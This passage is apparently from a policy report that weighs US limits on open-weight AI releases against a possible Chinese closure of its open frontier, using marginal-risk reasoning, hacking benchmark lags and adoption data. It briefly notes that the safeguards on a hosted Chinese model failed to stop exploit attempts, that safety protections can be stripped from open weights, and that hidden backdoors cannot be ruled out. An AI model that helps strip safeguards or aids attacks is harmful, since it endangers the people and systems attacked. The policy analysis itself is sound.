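Neither instrument closes the Chinese frontier in the sense defined earlier, because a developer can still publish its best model under both. There is still a serious argument that they will end large open releases. The parameter test would cover nearly every planned flagship, and the exemption for public technology would not cover unpublished models. Future releases would then depend on an automatic licence, which the ministry could presumably withdraw. The malicious-code entry allows officials to move a strong hacking model from the restricted list to the prohibited one, where no licence could permit its export. Companies also have to work out for themselves which rules apply, only months after officials discussed national security charges for leaks. Cautious company lawyers might advise against publishing even if the ministry would have agreed.

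Whether the draft prohibits exporting a model depends on the data used to train it, according to both 荣 and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Some English-language coverage makes the draft look harsher than it is. In the same Global Times article, an industry researcher said that "core large models" are in the prohibited category, which on its own sounds like a ban on exporting China's best models.

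The other reading is that the rules mainly regularise what the laboratories were already doing, and the evidence so far fits it better. In July, Reuters described talks about limiting overseas access to the best models, but the October draft is much milder. The rules leave out hosted access and promise an automatic licence for open publication. MiniMax registered models before releasing them. Moonshot published what was then the strongest downloadable model less than three weeks after the notice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, interprets the draft's purpose similarly, as letting Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing a better view of sensitive transfers.

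All of this evidence comes from the first seven weeks, when only the registration duty applied. It cannot show how officials would handle a licence application for a model much stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because no laboratory has had to submit one.

The rules make a later closure easier. Until October, the government would have had to find a legal basis for stopping a release and then pressure each company. Under the revised catalogue, the ministry would learn of every large release in advance and could hold one back by taking longer over the licence. It could end large open releases altogether, without changing the thresholds, by removing open-sourcing from the list of cases that qualify for automatic approval. Chinese companies could still sell hosted access to the same models abroad.

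## What a US release adds when no equivalent can be downloaded

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could obtain anyway. If an order stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing large models, US officials would have to compare each new American model with increasingly old Chinese ones. The claim that a US limit would start to work once China closed depends on how large the marginal risk of American releases becomes.

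### Marginal risk

The term "marginal risk" spread through the debate on open weights in 2024, largely because of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Researchers had been warning that open models could help people make bioweapons, run scams or produce disinformation. The paper argued that such warnings meant little without asking how far open models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, for instance, but so can the internet. An earlier policy brief had called for the same comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University.

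The test from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the test to two cases. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim. They found little from automated searches for software flaws, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this.

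The finding on software flaws is now outdated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a listing by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The six steps still apply, but GLM-5.3 is now part of the existing risk that any new release has to exceed.

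As a formula, the idea is a subtraction:

> **Added risk** = risk when people can get the new model and everything else − risk when they can get only everything else

How much risk an American release adds depends on what people can use without it, including published weights, hosted services, search engines, ordinary hacking tools and human expertise. The release adds almost no risk if a Chinese laboratory is about to publish an equally good model, but accounts for nearly the whole increase if that laboratory withholds its model. Chinese closure therefore means that the American decision determines whether anyone can download a model that good. It does not make the American model more dangerous, because total risk after the American release is about the same in both cases.

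### Choosing what to compare with

Chinese closure matters only if an official compares an American model with what people can already download, which is the comparison behind the claim that China makes American limits pointless. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead starts from the risk of an attack without any language model, so an American model adds the same amount whatever China publishes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, sets the intensity of safety testing by a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds that frontier gets the heaviest scrutiny, and one well below it gets a light check. This suits Z.ai, whose own models trail the closed frontier. Chinese closure would not change the result under this scheme either.

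Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model's risks with those of existing open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, because an attacker could do the same. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

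Some of the strongest open-weight models at that time were Chinese. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, against 145.8 for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier and 142.2 for DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025. The margins of error overlap, and a general index is a poor measure of biological capability. Still, if the Chinese models had not been released, the same test might have shown a larger advance, though the comparison with o3 would not have changed.

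If each release is compared only with earlier open models, total risk can grow a great deal through increases that each look small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases compound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls developers' use of this comparison for open weights a slippery slope and bad risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticised Google DeepMind for allowing itself to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

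Chinese closure would remove one source of this upward drift, because Chinese releases would no longer raise the baseline for American ones. But American developers could keep raising it by themselves. Four American releases, each three months ahead of the one before, would look modest individually but together would advance public access by a year. An official deciding on a rule for all American developers should therefore count as "everything else" only what people could download if none of the releases the rule could stop happened.

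### How far downloadable models trail

Researchers usually estimate the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that scored about as well as the open one and counting the time between their release dates.

In July 2026 AISI did this for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work that needs a decade's experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also ran models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

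The overall estimate of the gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer network simulations than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may have been slightly smaller. But two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI could not predict from its estimate when open models would match them.

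AISI then tested Kimi K3 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed six and seven.

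The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers did not convert these results into a lag in months, and a model can be only a few months behind and still lack the ability an attacker most wants.

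Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the closed frontier in general ability from January to May 2026, based on daily comparisons. That figure counts an open model as caught up when the closed model is not significantly better, and it rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising 14 points a year, which would put the lag closer to seven months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

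The newest general figures on how far open models lag behind closed ones are Raschka's, for 3 December. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi's lag had grown by 29 days since its release, because the best open model falls another day behind every day until someone publishes a better one.

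| Measurement | Model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model on each day | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

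The estimates differ partly because the methods do. Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, while NIST, of which CAISI is part, put it about four months behind. An official who needs a single figure could reasonably use anything from three to eight months for Chinese weights, but should be wary of a policy that works only at one end of that range.

### A worked example

Suppose Chinese weights trail the closed frontier by six months when they come out, and an American developer wants to publish a model three months behind it. While Chinese laboratories keep publishing, the American release moves the best downloadable model forward by three months of progress.

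Now suppose that Chinese laboratories stopped publishing twelve months ago and that nobody else filled the gap. The last Chinese model was six months behind when it came out, and the frontier has since moved on by another twelve, so it is now 18 months behind. The American model, still three months behind the frontier, advances public access by 15 months. In general:

> **Advance** = Chinese lag at the last release + time since that release − American lag

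Converting the example's months into ability requires a rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts the longest tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace, three months of progress multiplies task length by 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, and 15 months multiplies it by 2^(15/3.6), or about 18.

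If the best closed models could handle 32-hour tasks, the American model could handle tasks of about 18 hours. The best Chinese alternative could handle tasks of about 10 hours if Chinese laboratories were still publishing their models, and one hour if they had stopped a year before.

The result is sensitive to the doubling rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, though newer models have since beaten that trend. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

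| Doubling time | Factor while China publishes | Factor after 12 months of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 18 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 9 |
| 5.7 months | 1.4 | 6 |

Epoch's index rises by a steady number of points instead of doubling. On that index, the American release would add 3.5 points if China were still publishing its models and 17.5 points if China had stopped a year earlier. Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

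The example makes several assumptions:

- The closed frontier keeps moving at its recent pace.
- No developer in another country publishes a better model in the meantime, and no American developer does either.
- The old Chinese model does not improve after its release.
- The American developer can publish something only three months behind the frontier. Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.
- Longer tasks mean more danger.

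The effect is smaller with figures closer to those of December 2026. Ergo added nothing by this measure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last Chinese model published, it would be 429 days behind the frontier in November 2027. An American model that trailed by 175 days, as Ergo did, would then advance public access by 254 days, or a little over eight months. At METR's rate, that is a factor of about five. The increase from zero is still large, and it comes from the passage of time, with American open models no closer to the frontier.

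The last assumption on the list is the weakest, because harm does not rise smoothly with task length. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, increasing a model's task length from one hour to two may make no difference, but increasing it from 15 to 25 may make the attack possible. Tse and colleagues recommend looking for "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether someone can carry out a given attack. A 15-month advance is much more likely than a three-month advance to give a model one of these capabilities. But the factor of 18 does not identify which one, so the official still has to show that.

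A Chinese closure would also change how long a US limit keeps a model from the public. In the example, while China publishes, blocking the American release delays public access to that level of ability by about three months, until a Chinese laboratory matches it. After closure, the delay lasts until another developer releases a comparable model. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders who use the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In the example, an American release cuts that time from six months to three if China is publishing, and from 18 months to three if China stopped a year ago.

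Withholding a US model would also hurt defenders. A hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company, for example, would miss out on 15 months of progress. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that their framework does not weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits, or account for the downsides of not releasing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a disagreement about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for instance, can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. On Papadatos's view, a sudden jump of 15 months would be worse than the same progress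 in small steps, since defenders would have to adapt to it all at once.

### Old weights with new training and tools

The worked example assumes the last Chinese model stays as it was released, but anyone with enough skill and computing power could keep training it. Z.ai has shown how much further training can achieve. It launched GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the two use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

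Most attackers could not repeat this, because Z.ai has engineers, data and chips that they lack. But only one group has to do the work, since, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. After a Chinese closure, companies elsewhere would have good commercial reasons to keep improving Kimi or GLM, and some would probably share their versions.

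Old models can also complete longer tasks when given larger token budgets. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a rerun of the hacking tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, had failed, with the limit raised to 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that would otherwise take about six months at METR's rate of progress. Open weights are cheap enough to make large budgets practical. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

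If further training and bigger budgets recovered six of the twelve months lost to closure, the American release would advance access by nine months, a factor of about 5.7, instead of 15 months. New models benefit from the same techniques, however, so an official should compare the best versions that someone could make of the new model and of the older open ones. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before testing it, but the older models need the same treatment, or the comparison will exaggerate what the new one adds.

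### Hosted models and stolen weights

A Chinese model that remains available as a hosted service also belongs in "everything else". How much it helps an attacker depends on what the provider refuses. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the testers used a hosted version. The safeguards on that version did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The two institutes tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary users cannot switch those safeguards off.

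A criminal who needed help with hacking could therefore have got much of it from Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. If Chinese laboratories closed their weights but kept services like that one open, an American release would add much less hacking ability than the worked example suggests. It would still add some, because the Chinese provider would control access to its service, and a criminal might not want a Chinese company to read the plans for an attack. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe, partly because a provider may struggle to distinguish a criminal looking for software flaws from a security professional doing the same. Officials should test what foreign customers can get from a Chinese service before counting it as closed. If Beijing limited access to domestic users, criminals elsewhere would lose most of this help.

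Theft is harder to account for in a policy because nobody can predict it. The nearest precedent is the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA 1. Meta had restricted access to the model's weights, but they spread far beyond the approved users, partly through peer-to-peer file sharing. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode to show that such restrictions are difficult to enforce. If someone posted the weights of a leading closed model online, the best downloadable model would reach the frontier at once, and most of what a release limit had been withholding would be public.

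An intelligence service that stole the weights would more likely keep them than publish them. It would then have a model that the public lacked, whether or not an American company released anything. A US release therefore adds the least risk from states that can steal or train their own frontier models, and more from criminal gangs that depend on downloads. Chinese closure would affect those gangs far more than the Chinese state, which would still have access to the models its laboratories withheld.

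### One dangerous skill

A gap in months is an average over many tasks, so a model can be ordinary overall and excellent at one harmful task. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks.

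Overall rankings can also understate how much a US release would help attackers. Ergo has a lower general score than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi's training, so a weaker American model without that filter could be more useful to a criminal. For the same reason, GLM-5.3 may have been the best downloadable model for hacking in December 2026, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro led the general index.

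Kapoor and colleagues' first step, naming a threat, implies that officials would need a separate baseline for each dangerous ability. DeepSeek uses separate baselines when it sorts its own models into release tiers. The clock in the worked example would also run separately for each ability. If every Chinese laboratory filtered out only hacking skills, the clock for hacking would start on the day the last unfiltered model came out, and the clocks for biology and fraud would not start.

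## The argument that limits only cede ground to China

Supporters of this argument say US limits on open weights would not make anyone safer and would hand users and influence to China. They developed it while Chinese laboratories were publishing their best models. Some think it would become stronger if those laboratories stopped doing so, although an American release would then add far more to what criminals can download.

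### How its supporters put it

The Trump administration wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". It wanted leading American open models "founded on American values" but left the decision to release a model to its developer. In the chapter on diplomacy, it warned that failing to meet foreign demand for American AI would be an "unforced error" that sent other countries to America's rivals.

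That warning covers all AI exports, from chips to applications, so a government could heed it by selling access to closed models without releasing any weights. The argument that limits cede ground to China also depends on some foreign customers insisting on having the weights. Hedlin thinks they do, because open models are often cheaper and because companies want to train a model on their own tasks without sending their data to anyone.

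*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, never mentions China, but it warns against premature restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* notes that the letter followed reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models, so the signers had in mind restrictions based on a model's origin as well as limits on American releases.

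Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out servers. Companies with closed models would gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out two days before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, but Anthropic did not.

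The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most developed version of this argument in *Model Panic*. It asks whether restricting access to a model controls the capability or only decides who can get it easily. Its main example is the Commerce Department's decision to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, starting on 12 June 2026, over hacking concerns. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. R Street argues that a developer in Jakarta or Nairobi will use whatever is available rather than wait for Washington to settle its access policies.

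Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. People can download comparable foreign weights.
2. Users who cannot get American weights will take the foreign ones.
3. Their choice costs the United States influence, revenue or security.
4. The limit prevents no harm, because the capability is available anyway.

The conclusion that limits *only* cede ground depends heavily on the claim that they prevent no harm. If a limit prevents some harm, officials can weigh that benefit against the loss of users. A closed Chinese frontier would directly weaken the claim that comparable weights are available, because the newest downloadable Chinese models would get older every month. The other three claims need separate treatment.

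### Where users would go

No American developer has faced a release limit, so no figures show how users respond to one. The adoption figures instead show how readily people choose Chinese models when American ones are also available.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Chinese models were also the base for most new derivatives, which are modified versions that other developers publish. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* ("Chinese models lead usage for a 30th week"; Liu, 2026) reported a similar lead in token traffic on OpenRouter but a different pattern in spending.

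| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About a quarter | Lambert and Brand |
| Traffic among OpenRouter's nine busiest models, 16–22 November 2026 | 111 trillion tokens | 19 trillion tokens | Liu |
| Top model's share of OpenRouter spending on writing code, November 2026 | 10.1% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 22% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Liu |

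All of these measures are rough. Automated systems download small models repeatedly, while a cloud company may download a large one once and serve it to millions. OpenRouter's figures leave out traffic to developers' own apps and APIs. Alibaba claims 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months (Rai 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), an average of 500 million a month, while Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February. Their count covers a narrower set of models, which probably explains much of the difference.

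The June shutdown is R Street's best evidence that American restrictions push users towards China, but by Liu's count, Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter every week since the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the shutdown. The shutdown may have added to the lead but did not start it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives price as the main reason. Any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

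If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing model weights, the effect on customers would depend on why they had chosen Chinese models. Those who wanted cheap answers could still buy them, because the October draft rules do not restrict hosted access. Alibaba already distributes Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, as Rai reported. The premise about users would still hold for these customers, but more weakly, because only the developer could host the newest model. That would end the competition that keeps prices low and require customers to send their data to a Chinese company.

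Customers who need the weights on their own machines would have no new Chinese model to switch to. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* predicts that existing products built on Chinese models would keep working but gradually fall behind. A US limit would then leave these customers with ageing weights or a model from a third country, such as one from France's Mistral. Closure might also be partial. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to keep releasing basic models freely, so Chinese developers would still compete for customers who can manage with a smaller one.

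### What losing them would cost

People who make this argument usually mean that the US would cede influence. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in *Two Loops* (2026) in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads developers to improve them, and the improvements attract more adopters. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026, against 82,506 for Google's models, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research.

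A lead like this can disappear quickly. In Lambert and Brand's data, Europe led after ChatGPT's release, thanks to Mistral, followed by the United States with Meta's Llama and then China. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, and Llama's fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter peaked at 37% in January 2025, and a year later no Llama model was among the ten with the most traffic.

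So the United States can win back ground it cedes, and a country that stops publishing competitive models should expect to lose users to better free ones, as happened with Llama. But if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing open weights and nobody published a better open model, Qwen could keep its position for years without new releases.

Lost revenue is a weaker reason to worry. Chinese models carry most of the measured traffic on OpenRouter, but Claude gets the largest share of spending on most kinds of task, as Liu notes. A developer that publishes weights gives up much of the money it could make from selling access, so limits on open releases would mostly hurt companies that sell hosting, chips and applications around open models. Closed American developers might even gain.

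The security concern is that Western companies and allies would depend on Chinese software. Sequoia's investors add that even with a model's weights, no one can prove that it contains no hidden backdoor. If Chinese labs closed their frontier models, this concern would shrink for future products but stay the same for those that already run on Qwen or Kimi.

### Whether a limit would still prevent nothing

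The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that limits prevent no harm, stating flatly that foreign open models will remain available whatever US policy does to American developers. This assumes that Beijing will keep allowing Chinese developers to release them. If that prediction is wrong, a US limit could keep many months of new capability from people who rely on downloads.

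One of R Street's arguments against limits does not depend on China. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results on the same code from older open-weight models working in parallel. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The models it described were American and their weights are already public, so they would still be available if Chinese labs stopped releasing theirs.

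The result deserves less weight than R Street gives it. Vidoc and Aisle searched code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, which is easier than searching code that might contain none. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Kimi K3, for example, failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on known Chrome flaws. Many adequate models working together can do some of what a stronger model does, but nobody has shown that they can do all of it.

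Foreign substitutes can also weaken export controls on chip-making equipment, but the administration's Action Plan keeps those controls. It asks allies to adopt them too, and not to "backfill" by selling what American companies cannot. Washington has no comparable way to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing weights. If Beijing stopped them for its own reasons, the largest source of substitutes for American open-weight models would disappear without any negotiation.

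### The case for filling the gap

R Street draws the opposite conclusion and rejects a US limit. It argues that Beijing may soon restrict access to China's best models, and that this makes a strong American open ecosystem "even more pressing".

If China stopped releasing open weights, banks and hospitals that keep data on their own machines would still want new models, and so would researchers who need to study how a model works internally. An American developer with a model like Ergo, which had to compete with Kimi in December 2026, would have this market nearly to itself. Others would build on its model and make it the new default, as they did with Llama and then Qwen. China would suffer the losses that R Street expects American restrictions to cause the United States, including lost users and a reputation as an unreliable supplier. R Street thinks American open models could become the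 only option that neither government restricts.

Speed would matter because Chinese companies have reversed decisions to withhold weights before, so the opening might last only a few months. If Washington spent that time debating a limit, Chinese companies could release weights again before their old users had switched to other models.

Hedlin also makes a safety argument for American leadership. The United States has more safety researchers and about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, so it is better placed to find ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models or add protections that users cannot easily strip out. Publishing American models would spread those methods. This would help ordinary users, but an attacker could still choose an old, unprotected Chinese model. The protections would also have to hold, because a new American model whose safeguards had been removed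 would be the strongest tool available to attackers.

An American open-weight release wins few extra users and enables few extra attacks while Chinese weights are good, but it does much more of both once those weights are old. The case for filling the gap and the case for limits both rest on this fact.

American developers might also struggle to fill the gap. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) ("For seven months, American open models have copied China's homework") summarises Hugging Face's summer report. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion in all seven. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab trained its own model, Inkling, from scratch, but then trained it further on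 data generated by Kimi K2.5. Sequoia's investors explain that the terms for GPT and Claude forbid using their outputs this way. If Chinese labs stopped releasing open models, American developers would therefore lose models to adapt and a source of training data, as well as a competitor.

Sequoia's investors and Hedlin both suggest that the closed American companies sell other American developers the right to train on their models' answers. Hedlin also proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would promise developers tens of billions of dollars and pay only when they deliver open models that meet set standards for performance and safety.

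The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead. The leading American laboratories want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being sued for collusion. Under the plan, a laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American open releases have been occasional and voluntary, so developers cannot plan products around them.

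A laboratory that did not want the protection would owe nothing, and "capable" could come to mean whatever suited the laboratories. But Chinese closure would make even a modest schedule useful. If nobody published anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year, the best downloadable model would be about 15 months behind the closed frontier. An American company that then released the best model from a year earlier would lead other downloadable models by about three months and win their users, without publishing anything near the frontier.

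### Market share or less access

People who accept all of this can still disagree about policy because they may have different goals. An official who wants market share should see Chinese closure as a reason to publish more, while one who wants to keep dangerous capability away from criminals should see it as the first time a limit could really work. The administration wants both. In its Action Plan, it leaves release decisions to developers and also directs government testers to look for national security risks in frontier models. For an official with both goals, the case for a limit depends largely on whether American developers could win the market with models that fall below a release threshold.

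The download figures suggest they could. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In Hugging Face's summer report, which covers many more kinds of model, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to Wallstreetcn. The four most used models on OpenRouter in late November were all "Flash" versions, the lighter and cheaper models in their families. Two mid-sized American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, drew 17 to 20 times the downloads Lambert and Brand would expect for their size. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of the downloads expected for theirs.

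There are reasons to doubt this. Download counts exaggerate the use of small models, for the reasons already given. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in ability can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best open model by default. If American flagships stayed private while Chinese ones kept being released openly, American developers might lose users for models of every size. However, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* raises the possibility that the United States could have the smartest open models again and still see them used far less than Chinese ones.

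Chinese closure would remove much of this difficulty. If Beijing also held back its largest models, the best open models from both countries would be below the threshold for withholding, and American developers would only have to lead among those smaller models. But the two countries' thresholds would have to be close together. If the US threshold were far lower, only Chinese laboratories could publish models between the two, and the ceding-ground argument would still fully apply to those models.

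A limit could also target particular abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in coding spending on OpenRouter even though hacking material had been filtered out of its training. An American developer that had to filter out the same material might lose few paying users.

The ceding-ground argument is strongest against a ban and much weaker against a test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but holds that their developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels just as closed developers should. How much ground that would cede depends on how long the review takes. Moonshot's twelve-day delay did not stop K3.1 Pro from becoming the best downloadable model, and a review of a few weeks would probably do little harm to an American developer. With a six-month review, the developer could lose most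 of its lead over an open Chinese rival, but the loss could be much smaller if the Chinese laboratories had stopped publishing their models.

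## Chinese military and laboratory use of US open weights

When an American company publishes a model's weights, people in China can download them, including those who work for the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some American politicians consider this reason enough to limit such releases. In 2024 Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, he called the bill necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". McCaul was reacting to news about a model called ChatBIT.

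### ChatBIT

In early November 2024, the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted a tool that would gather and process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

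Accounts disagree about which Llama they used. One copy of the Reuters text has "Llama 2 13B", while the copy in the Pakistani magazine Profit has "Llama 13B". *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) mentions Llama 2 but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens. That description fits only the original Llama, which leaked in March 2023. So the best-documented military use of American weights probably began with weights that Meta had tried to restrict.

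Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning doesn't need trillions of tokens. Meta had already done the training that does, and the downloaded weights contained the results. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper on LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers in each layer, so a small team can adapt a model at low cost. Llama gave the researchers a general fluency they would otherwise have had to train or find elsewhere. Their own records could teach the model military vocabulary and a style of answer, and probably not much more.

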